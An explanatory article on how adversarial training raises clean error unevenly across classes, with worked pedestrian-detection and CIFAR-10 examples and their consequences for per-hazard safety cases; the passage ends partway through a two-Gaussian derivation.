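# How adversarial training shifts accuracy between classes, and what that does to safety claims about specific hazards

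## Adversarial training, per-class accuracy and safety claims

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will often give the wrong label after someone changes the pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, engineers alter images this way on purpose and train the model to label them correctly too. The resulting hardened model usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the baseline model, which is the same model after normal training. The extra mistakes fall on some classes of object far more than on others. Anyone whose safety argument depends on the model recognising one kind of object, such as a pedestrian or a malignant mole, therefore needs the accuracy for that class as well as the average.

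Suppose a car's camera software classifies what lies ahead as pedestrians, vehicles or empty road, and its engineers harden the model against tampered images. On 1,000 ordinary test images, the hardened model gets 943 right, only 4 fewer than the baseline model. But it misses 20 of the 100 pedestrians in the test set, while the baseline model misses 8. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

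Researchers do harden driving models like this. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for instance, does so for stop-sign detection and distance prediction. Some published results show the same pattern as the invented case, but they are milder. *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (2024) hardened TED, a detector that finds objects in laser-scanner data, and tested it on the KITTI street scenes. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the objects of a class without false alarms. On unaltered data, the score rose from 87.91 to 88.29 for cars and fell from 67.86 to 67.02 for pedestrians, while the mean over cars, pedestrians and cyclists fell from 77.20 to 77.02. These losses are small, and the pedestrian score rose slightly for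 the other two detectors in the study.

Published results sometimes don't show how hardening affected pedestrian detection. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022), a camera detector for cars and pedestrians had a mean average precision of 27.55 before hardening against pixel noise and 27.10 after it, but the results tables give no separate pedestrian score for the hardened version. In other cases, the average itself falls sharply. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that hardened object detectors lose nearly 30% on clean images, a drop that is hard to overlook.

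### Training against an attacker

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a quick way to make one, the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error.

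The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its true label, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the output gets further from the true label. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from an allowed set *S*. For images, *S* usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε, called the perturbation radius. A common choice for ε is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

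The inner step, the maximum, is the attack. It holds the parameters fixed and searches for the allowed change to the input that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues approximate this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the radius, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the radius if it has left. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Training alternates between the two for each batch. With five attack steps per batch, the camera detector above took five times as long to train as its baseline.

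Adversarial training against a weak attack can leave the model with no protection. The same study trained a version of the detector against a one-step attack. Its mean average precision was fine on clean images, at 27.51, but fell to 0.24 under a single noise pattern added to every image, below the baseline's 0.74. The version trained on five-step attacks kept 25.78 under the same noise, but it had no protection against noise tailored to the individual image sequence.

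The symbol 𝔼 in the formula is an average over all the training data, and it is where the trouble with classes gets in. One can split it up by class, writing π_c for the share of the data that belongs to class *c*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} L\big] \;=\; \sum_{c}\, \pi_c\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} L \,\big|\, y=c\big]$$

The training objective has no separate term for the pedestrian class, so training can increase the loss on pedestrians if the loss on vehicles falls by enough to lower the total. Optimising the average gives very poor guarantees for the weakest class, according to *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023).

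### Clean, robust and boundary error

Three error rates describe a hardened model. In each definition *f(x)* is the label that the model gives to input *x*.

- Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong: Pr( *f(x)* ≠ *y* ). Clean accuracy is the rest.
- Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right when unaltered, but wrong after some change within the perturbation radius: Pr( *f(x)* = *y*, and *f(x+δ)* ≠ *y* for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ). The name refers to the fact that such inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary, where its label switches.
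- Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the radius, counting no change at all, gives a wrong label: Pr( *f(x+δ)* ≠ *y* for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ). Robust accuracy is the rest.

The decomposition that links them comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \text{clean error} \;+\; \text{boundary error}$$

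Robust error is exactly the sum of clean error and boundary error. Clean errors are inputs the model gets wrong before any attack, and boundary errors are inputs it gets right until an attacker alters them. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. They measured an average clean error of 15.5% and an average boundary error of 40.9%, which add up to a robust error of 56.4%.

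Testers can't try every possible change to an input, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the failures. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it.

All three rates can also be computed for a single class by counting only the inputs whose true label is *c*, and the sum still holds. (Xu and colleagues define a class's boundary error without requiring that the model classify the clean input correctly. Taken literally, their definition counts some inputs as both clean errors and boundary errors, so the condition is needed.) Adversarial training can move clean error and boundary error in opposite directions. For the class "cat", Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the robust error from 100% to about 82% but raised the clean error from 11.3% to about a third. Robust accuracy on cats therefore improved, even though the model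 misses roughly three times as many cats in ordinary, unattacked photographs.

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method, TRADES, which many later studies use alongside PGD training. Its objective has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

In this formula *f(x)* is the model's full output, a score for every class. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The second compares the outputs on the clean input and an altered version *x′*, without using the true label, and is large when a small change to the input can change the output a lot. The factor 1/λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from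 91.3% to 81.7%. On the much easier handwritten digits of MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, so the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness varies by class, but TRADES sets it with a single λ for all classes. When Xu and colleagues raised 1/λ from 1 to 6, average clean error rose from 14.6% to 19.6%, and clean error in the worst class rose from 31.2% to 39.1%.

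### Reading a confusion matrix

Per-class clean accuracy has an older name, recall: the share of the true members of a class that the model recognises. The miss rate is what remains, so a recall of 92% means a miss rate of 8%. Both come from a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true class of each test input against the model's output. Here are the counts behind the invented camera test:

| True class | Model | Output: pedestrian | Output: vehicle | Output: empty road | Recall |
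|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (100) | Baseline | 92 | 3 | 5 | 92% |
| | Hardened | 80 | 6 | 14 | 80% |
| Vehicle (500) | Baseline | 5 | 475 | 20 | 95% |
| | Hardened | 4 | 478 | 18 | 95.6% |
| Empty road (400) | Baseline | 8 | 12 | 380 | 95% |
| | Hardened | 5 | 10 | 385 | 96.3% |

Reading along the rows gives recall. The pedestrian miss rate rises from 8% to 20%, but overall accuracy falls only from 94.7% to 94.3%, because pedestrians are a tenth of the test set and small gains on vehicles and empty road offset most of the loss.

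Precision is the share of "pedestrian" outputs, counted in the first column, that are correct. The baseline model outputs "pedestrian" 105 times and is right 92 times, or 88%. The hardened model does so 89 times and is right 80 times, or 90%. An engineer who checked only precision would conclude that hardening had helped.

It also matters what the model mistakes pedestrians for. A car may well brake for a pedestrian it has classified as a vehicle, but it has no reason to brake for one it has classified as empty road, and the number of pedestrians classified as empty road rises from 5 to 14. Attacks can shift errors in the same direction. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that when a driving detector was attacked with the fast gradient sign method, its outputs shifted toward the "Background" class, meaning that it failed to report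 objects.

Researchers mostly discuss these gaps under the heading of fairness. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that gaps between classes exist in normally trained models and tend to widen with adversarial training. They warned that an average can give a false sense of robustness when the weak class is a critical one, such as "human" in autonomous driving. Xu and colleagues named the problem "robust fairness", and the classes they had in mind were mainly cats, cars and traffic signs. Their paper brings in groups of people through an example, a face-identification system that might protect some ethnic communities less well than others. Readers can easily confuse classes with groups of people because Xu and colleagues borrowed one of their two criteria, equal accuracy across classes, from research on the equal treatment of people. Equal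 accuracy is a poor target for safety, because a model that misses 20% of every class meets it and still misses 20% of pedestrians.

### Hazards, safety cases and a changed model

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian in its path. A pedestrian recall of 80% is a property of one component. Whether it leads to the hazard depends on the car's speed, how many camera frames the software gets before it must act, and whether another sensor detects the pedestrian. A chapter of *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) examines whether a larger drop in a model's accuracy under attack makes driving more dangerous, and finds that detection precision does not always indicate how safe the driving is.

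A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be "in daylight, below 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path", supported by test results, analyses and records from the road. According to the summary in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, treats an argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence.

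Adversarial training bears on the second condition because it changes parameters throughout the network. The hardened model is therefore a different model from the baseline, even if both have the same architecture, training photographs and output classes. The pedestrian recall of 92% was measured on the baseline model, so it does not establish the recall of the hardened model used in the car.

This is easy to miss because hardening sounds like a patch that closes a weakness and leaves the rest alone, and because the hardened component still accepts the same images and returns the same kinds of label. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reasonably suggests that an update which preserves a component's interface contract may need only local re-assurance, whereas a changed abstraction boundary may invalidate several downstream claims. Whether a hardened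 classifier preserves its contract depends on what the contract covers. If it specifies only the output format, hardening does not breach it, and the mistaken belief that the downstream braking software can still count on 92% goes uncorrected. If it includes a miss rate for pedestrians, a retest will show that the hardened classifier breaches it.

Researchers who study model updates have a measure for part of this. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over *N* test inputs as

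$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\;\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big)$$

where **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the camera example overall accuracy drops by 4 images in 1,000. Behind that net figure stand at least 12 negative flips, all of them pedestrians, and at least 8 images of vehicles and empty road that the hardened model newly gets right. The true number of flips could be much higher, since a flip in each direction within the same class leaves the confusion matrix as it was. Robustness can regress in the same manner, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) sets out: an input that withstood attack with the old model may fall to it with the new one, even when average robustness has improved.

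Recent guidance on safety assurance treats retraining as a reason to reopen the safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, says a deployment claim "can lapse without an obvious failure" after changes such as fine-tuning or replacing a model. It recommends an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change and says a better average benchmark score is not enough to justify deploying an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also says retraining can invalidate static evidence. It proposes tying claims to a particular version of the system and comparing each version with the previous one. For the camera model, that comparison would have to include the pedestrian row.

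## How much accuracy each class loses

The pedestrian counts above were invented, but Xu and colleagues measured the same effect on real photographs. They trained PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, twice on CIFAR-10, once normally (the baseline) and once with PGD adversarial training at a perturbation radius of 8/255. They then measured each class's error on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack. The table lists the classes from hardest to easiest for the baseline model. Errors are percentages, and the ratio column divides the adversarially trained model's clean error by the baseline's.

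| Class | Baseline clean error | Hardened clean error | Increase (points) | Ratio | Hardened robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 23.5 | 3.1 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 16.9 | 2.7 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 74.7 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 51.5 |
| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 42.3 |
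| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 44.9 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 34.3 |

Adversarial training raises clean error by about 10 percentage points on average across the ten classes. The increase is more than twice the average for cats and less than a third of it for ships.

Adversarial training makes the model more robust than the baseline, which misclassifies every image of every class under attack. But the classes that lose the most accuracy on clean images also gain the least robustness. Of 1,000 cat photographs, the adversarially trained model classifies 173 correctly under attack, but it misclassifies 235 more clean images than the baseline does. Of 1,000 car photographs, it classifies 657 correctly under attack and misclassifies 43 more clean images.

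Xu and colleagues report slightly different clean errors for cats in different places: 35% in the abstract, 32.8% in the main text, 34.8% in the class-by-class tables and 33.8% in a later comparison of training methods. Separate training runs, or copies of the model saved at different times, could easily produce a spread of two points. The finding doesn't depend on this spread, but it matters to someone who has to show that a miss rate stays below a fixed limit, and they should measure more than one training run.

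The baseline model's errors only roughly predict which classes will lose the most accuracy. Its error is 6.4% on birds and 5.2% on horses. After adversarial training, the error rises to 23.3% on birds and 9.8% on horses. From the baseline errors alone, an engineer could reasonably have guessed that cats and dogs would do badly, but would have had little reason to worry more about birds than about horses.

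### Does hardening create the gap or enlarge it?

Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes "originally negligible" under normal training, but they put the baseline errors at around 7±5%. That range runs from 2% to 12%, so the hardest class can have six times the error of the easiest.

The measured errors fit this. The baseline model misclassifies 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars, a ratio of 6.3. After adversarial training, the error rates are 34.8% and 6.1%, a ratio of 5.7. Adversarial training slightly reduced the ratio but tripled the gap between cats and cars, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points.

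The next table makes the same comparison for four more pairs of models. The ResNet56 and WRN-28-10 rows come from *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, a 2021 follow-up by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, who hardened both networks on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 8/255. The other rows are from Xu and colleagues. WRN stands for "wide residual network", a larger design, and SVHN is a set of photographed digits from house numbers. Each cell gives the baseline figure and then the hardened one. The gaps and ratios are calculated from the published errors.

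| Network and data | Clean error, weakest class (%) | Clean error, strongest class (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11.3 → 34.8 | 1.8 → 6.1 | 9.5 → 28.7 | 6.3 → 5.7 |
| WRN28, CIFAR-10 | 10.0 → 26.2 | 1.9 → 4.9 | 8.1 → 21.3 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 13.8 → 48.1 | 3.1 → 6.0 | 10.7 → 42.1 | 4.5 → 8.0 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 11.0 → 25.1 | 2.0 → 5.5 | 9.0 → 19.6 | 5.5 → 4.6 |
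| PreAct-ResNet18, SVHN | 6.1 → 19.8 | 2.7 → 6.2 | 3.4 → 13.6 | 2.3 → 3.2 |

The gap in points grows two- to fourfold in every row. The ratio falls in two rows, rises in two and stays the same in one. Whether adversarial training creates a disparity or scales up an existing one therefore depends on the measure and, for the ratio, also on the network and the data.

The relative comparison also depends on whether one divides errors or recalls. The ratio of cat errors to car errors is nearly the same in both models. But the ratio of recalls, calculated from the same four numbers, suggests a large new disparity, because the baseline model recognises cats 0.90 times as often as cars and the hardened model 0.69 times as often.

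A safety claim about a specific hazard needs that class's miss rate after adversarial training and its change from the baseline. It doesn't need these comparisons between classes, because equal accuracy across classes is a poor target for a safety claim.

The ratio is still useful for planning. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training multiplied PreAct-ResNet18's clean error on each class by 1.8 to 3.6. If a pedestrian classifier behaved similarly, a baseline miss rate of 8% would rise to between 14% and 29%. This is a guess based on different data, and only a test of the adversarially trained classifier can show its actual miss rate. But it suggests that classes that already have high miss rates stand to lose the most accuracy in absolute terms.

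### The same classes, whatever the network

The evidence on image data mostly suggests that different networks have the same weak classes, so an engineer probably can't avoid the problem by switching networks. Benz and colleagues (2020) trained many architectures on the same data with standard training and compared their strong and weak classes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models have exactly the same pattern of strong and weak classes and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Every pair of architectures scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

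Changing the training recipe mattered even less. The similarities stayed above 0.97 after changes to the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and the learning-rate schedule, and after weakening the penalty on large parameters.

The agreement was lower for digits, at only 0.64 for two small networks on MNIST and close to 0.84 on average for SVHN. Most MNIST classes have near 100% accuracy, so the remaining differences between them may be little more than noise.

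These comparisons used normally trained models. Benz and colleagues compared five adversarially trained ImageNet models and found similarities above 0.92, higher overall than among the normally trained models. They also found that the same classes were weak in an adversarially trained ResNet50 and its normally trained counterpart.

Cosine similarity ignores scale, however, so two models can have the same weak classes and a score near 1 while one does far worse on those classes. In the table above, accuracy on the weakest class before hardening was 86.2% for ResNet56 and 89.0% for WRN-28-10. After hardening, it was 51.9% and 74.9%, a gap of 23 points, while average clean accuracy differed by 6.5 points. Xu and colleagues found a smaller difference between architectures. Hardening raised the clean error on cats to 34.8% in PreAct-ResNet18 and to 24.6% in the wide network, where dogs became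 the weakest class at 26.2% error.

The choice of network probably can't change which classes are at risk, but it can change how much accuracy they lose. A per-class result for one adversarially trained network is therefore a poor substitute for testing another, even on the same data.

The pattern also extends beyond PGD training and per-pixel limits. Xu and colleagues repeated their measurement with a limit on the total size of the change rather than on each pixel. They also tested randomised smoothing, a defence that repeatedly adds random noise to the input and yields a mathematical guarantee. With smoothing, cats and dogs still had high errors, and cars and ships had low ones.

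### Gaps in accuracy under attack

Classes differ even more in accuracy when the model is under attack. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained models on six image datasets and tracked each class's robust accuracy during training. On MNIST, where overall robust accuracy passed 95%, the largest gap between two classes was 6 points. On SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, the largest gaps reached 40 to 50 points. On ImageNet the gap widened during training and ended at up to 80 points, but this covers only 12 randomly chosen classes out of 1,000, so the full gap could be wider.

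They also crossed four hardening methods with five attacks on CIFAR-10. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy and automobiles the highest in all 20 combinations. The size of the gap varied a great deal with the attack, as the results for the model with standard PGD training show:

| Attack | Average robust accuracy | Automobile | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer (images made to fool another model) | 80.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% |
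| One-step fast gradient sign method | 65.5% | 81.2% | 41.5% |
| PGD | 52.1% | 71.6% | 25.3% |

Accuracy on automobiles is 16 points lower under the strongest of these attacks than under the weakest, and accuracy on cats is 43 points lower. Tian and colleagues concluded that stronger attacks lower accuracy mainly by succeeding more often on the vulnerable classes. To exploit this, they built a version of PGD that rescales the model's confidence scores before calculating which way to push each pixel. Against one of the four hardened models, it lowered average robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Robust accuracy fell by 7.5 points on automobiles, 16.9 on cats and 24.9 on deer.

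Testing gives an upper bound on a class's robust accuracy, and that bound appears to be loosest for the classes where the model is weakest. A tester who runs only a quick attack will overestimate the model's robustness on cats by much more than on automobiles.

Tian and colleagues also recorded which wrong label the model gave each attacked image. Most mistakes were between similar classes. The model confused cats and dogs with each other, and in SVHN it often labelled a 6 as an 8, but it almost never confused dogs with trucks. How reassuring this is for a specific hazard depends on which classes resemble it. A car may still brake if the model labels an attacked image of a pedestrian as a cyclist, but the result is not reassuring if the class most similar to a distant pedestrian is a signpost.

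### A larger training radius

Engineers choose the perturbation radius, and a larger one protects against stronger attacks. In 2022 Ma, Wang and Liu, in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, asked what this choice does to the gap between classes. They hardened three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with training radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and then attacked all of them at radii of 16/255 and 20/255. To measure disparity they used the variance of robust accuracy across the *L* classes:

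$$\text{VCRA} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big(p_i - \bar{p}\big)^2$$

Here *p_i* is the robust accuracy of class *i*, and *p̄* is the average over classes. The variance is zero when all classes are equally robust.

On CIFAR-10, both the average robust accuracy and the variance between classes increased with the training radius. For ResNet18, tested with the one-step attack at 16/255, the average rose from 29.0% to 42.9% as the training radius grew from 4/255 to 16/255. The variance rose from 0.019 to 0.035, which means the standard deviation rose from about 14 to about 19 percentage points.

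The class figures that they published for ResNet50 under the same attack are more telling than the variance:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

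With stronger adversarial training, average robust accuracy rises by 12 points but robust accuracy on cats falls by 4, measured at the test radius the strongest training was meant for. A team that chose the training radius by average robust accuracy would pick 16/255 and leave its weakest class less robust than at any other setting.

These class figures are robust accuracies, so they don't show how the radius affects accuracy on ordinary photographs of cats. They were measured with the one-step attack, which was much weaker than PGD in Tian and colleagues' results, and at a test radius twice the usual 8/255. Ma and colleagues also reported single results without error bars.

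The variance between classes can be low because the model fails on nearly every image. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 16/255, the ResNet18 trained at 4/255 had an average robust accuracy of 3.5% and a variance of 0.001. The baseline model of Xu and colleagues had a robust error of 100% in all ten classes, so its variance was zero. Some of the growth in variance with the training radius comes from classes rising from near-zero accuracy. Under the one-step attack, the standard deviation divided by the average accuracy rises with the training radius for ResNet50 but falls slightly for ResNet18. Under PGD, it falls for both.

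Training harder for robustness doesn't always raise the weakest class's robust error. When Xu and colleagues raised the robustness weight 1/λ in TRADES from 1 to 6, the weakest class's robust error fell from 84.7% to 77.6%, while the average fell from 57.7% to 49.3%. The weakest class lost clean accuracy instead, as the earlier TRADES figures show. These results don't conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, who tested at twice the perturbation size (Xu and colleagues used 8/255). But nobody should assume in advance which of a class's two error rates, clean or robust, a stronger setting will raise.

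### Four measures of disparity, and what they rank highest

More recent work has moved from individual training experiments to published models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 22 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness, of which 17 classify CIFAR-10 and 5 classify ImageNet. They didn't attack the models. Their method gives each image a certified score, meaning a mathematical lower bound on how large a change would be needed to alter the label:

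$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{\sigma(f(x))_y - \max_{j\neq y}\sigma(f(x))_j,\; 0\Big\}$$

In words, take the model's confidence in the true class *y*, subtract its confidence in the strongest competitor, and multiply by a constant. If the model gets the image wrong, the score is zero. Averaging the scores over the images of class *k* gives that class's robustness, Ω_k. Shah and colleagues then define four measures over the *K* classes:

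- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the range, max Ω_k − min Ω_k.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) adapts the economists' measure of income inequality. It is Σ_i Σ_j |Ω_i − Ω_j| / (2K² Ω̄), where Ω̄ is the mean over classes, so it measures differences relative to the mean.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the score of the weakest class, min Ω_k.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) is Ω̄ − λ·RDI, with λ set to 0.5 in their experiments. It lowers a model's average according to its range. GREAT is the name of the earlier score that the method extends.

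Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Automobiles were the strongest in ten. The models came from different research groups and used different training methods, so this pattern is good evidence that the weak classes are a property of the data. Two of the ImageNet models had a WCR of 0.000, so to three decimals the method could guarantee no robustness for at least one class.

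Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be more unequal, which is true by RDI, an absolute measure, but not by NRGC, a relative one. Across the five ImageNet models, as robust accuracy on the leaderboard increases, RDI rises steadily from 1.126 to 1.231, while NRGC falls steadily from 0.454 to 0.299. The clean errors of Xu and colleagues show the same split between points and ratios.

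The choice of measure can change which model someone picks. By RDI, the fairest CIFAR-10 model is the leaderboard entry Wu2020, whose class scores have a range of 0.111, from 0.047 for dogs to 0.158 for its strongest classes. Another entry, Augustin_WRN_ext, looks much less fair, with a range of 0.319, but its weakest class, cats, scores 0.335, more than twice the score of Wu2020's best class. For a hazard that involves one class, the relevant number is WCR or that class's own Ω_k, not the range.

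Sampling error blurs some of these comparisons as well. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee each class score to within 0.069 at 95% confidence, and the range to within twice that. Wu2020's whole range is smaller than the margin. (The guarantee is a conservative one, so the true error is probably smaller.)

*GF-Score* scores certified robustness, not clean accuracy, and none of its 22 models is a normally trained baseline. It therefore can't show how much accuracy a class loses, or separate the effects of hardening from differences that existed before. It does show that the weak classes persist in models that researchers publish and compare. Researchers are still trying to shrink the gap, and Shah and colleagues list Amerehi and Healy's *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) among the recent attempts.

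### Classes with fewer examples

In most of these experiments the classes have equal numbers of training images, so a gap on CIFAR-10 can't come from a shortage of cat images. Hazard classes rarely have as many images as other classes. Malignant lesions are rarer than harmless ones in most collections, and pedestrians appear in fewer camera frames than cars. A rare class has a small weight π_c in the training objective, regardless of how hard it is to recognise.

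SVHN gives partial evidence on whether rarer classes lose more accuracy, since house numbers contain more low digits than high ones. Its main training set has nearly 14,000 examples of the digit 1 and roughly 5,000 each of 8, 9 and 0. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, adversarial training raised the clean error on 1s from 2.7% to 6.2% and on 8s from 6.1% to 19.8%, as one would expect if rarity were decisive. But the error rose less on 0s (3.6% to 8.8%) and 9s (5.3% to 11.4%) than on 3s (5.8% to 15.8%), which have about 8,500 examples. Rarity may well add to the loss, but on this evidence a class's resemblance to other classes matters at least as much. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that varied the size of one class and kept everything else fixed.

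### A gap that hardly moved

Adversarial training doesn't widen every kind of gap. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, adversarially trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the Adult Income data, a set of census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their main measure was the demographic-parity difference, the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the share of women. On clean data, it was 18.95 percentage points for the normally trained logistic regression and 18.48 for the adversarially trained one. For the neural network, it fell from 18.64 to 18.30.

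When Rivas and Frank attacked the models, the gap widened by about 5 points in the normally trained models and by less than 1 point in the hardened ones. They conclude that robust training stops an attacker from increasing the disparity but does not change the original disparity.

This setting is very different from classifying images of cats and cars. The groups are men and women, but the model predicts high or low income, so it doesn't have to recognise the groups. The demographic-parity difference compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group, whether or not it is right, so it can stay constant while errors change. The attacker could alter only six numerical fields, such as age and hours worked. The altered training examples moved no more than 0.1 standard deviations from the originals, although the nominal limit was 0.3.

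Perhaps most important, hardening lowered these models' accuracy only slightly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two income classes, fell by 2.4 points for the logistic regression and 0.7 points for the neural network. On CIFAR-10 the average loss was about 10 points, so losses could differ much more between classes.

Rivas and Frank also report a measure much closer to per-class recall, the gap between men and women in the share of true high earners whom the model identifies. On clean data, adversarial training raised the logistic regression's gap from 12.2 to 17.3 points, though the results varied by more than 4 points between the three training runs. The neural network's gap rose by less than a point. They cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training on the same census data increased a different unfairness measure, based on error rates.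 So the steady gap on clean data may be due more to the choice of measure than to adversarial training.

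## Why the hardest classes lose most

Adversarial training optimises an average, so it can trade accuracy in one class for accuracy in another. That doesn't explain why cats lose so much more accuracy than ships. Researchers disagree about whether a class is vulnerable because its members vary widely, because it is rare, or because it closely resembles another class. An engineer trying to predict which class will lose most accuracy would need to check something different under each explanation.

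### Two clouds of points

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. It has two equally common classes, and the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a centre:

$$x \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal{N}(\theta,\ \sigma_{+}^2 I) & \text{if } y=+1\\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\ \sigma_{-}^2 I) & \text{if } y=-1\end{cases}\qquad \sigma_+ > \sigma_-$$

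Class +1 is the harder class because its points scatter more widely. The classifier must separate the classes with a straight boundary. In an example, Xu and colleagues put the centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), gave the harder class a variance of 2 and the easier class 1, and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The error rates below come from putting these numbers into their formulas.

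Both coordinates are equally informative, so the best classifier adds them and compares the total with a threshold. The total depends only on a point's position along the line through the two centres. Measured from the midpoint, the harder class is centred at 2√2 ≈ 2.83 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the easier class is centred at −2.83 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier outputs "+1" for every point whose position is above a threshold *t*.

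The baseline model uses the threshold with the lowest average clean error. At that threshold the two bell curves have the same height, since moving it either way would add more errors in one class than it removed in the other:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-2.83}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\varphi(t+2.83)$$

Here φ is the standard bell curve. Taking logarithms gives *t*² + 16.97*t* + 6.61 = 0, and the solution between the centres is *t* ≈ −0.40. The threshold is 3.23 from the centre of the harder, more scattered class and 2.43 from the centre of the easier one. Even with the greater distance, 1.12% of the harder class's points fall on the wrong side, against 0.76% for the easier class.

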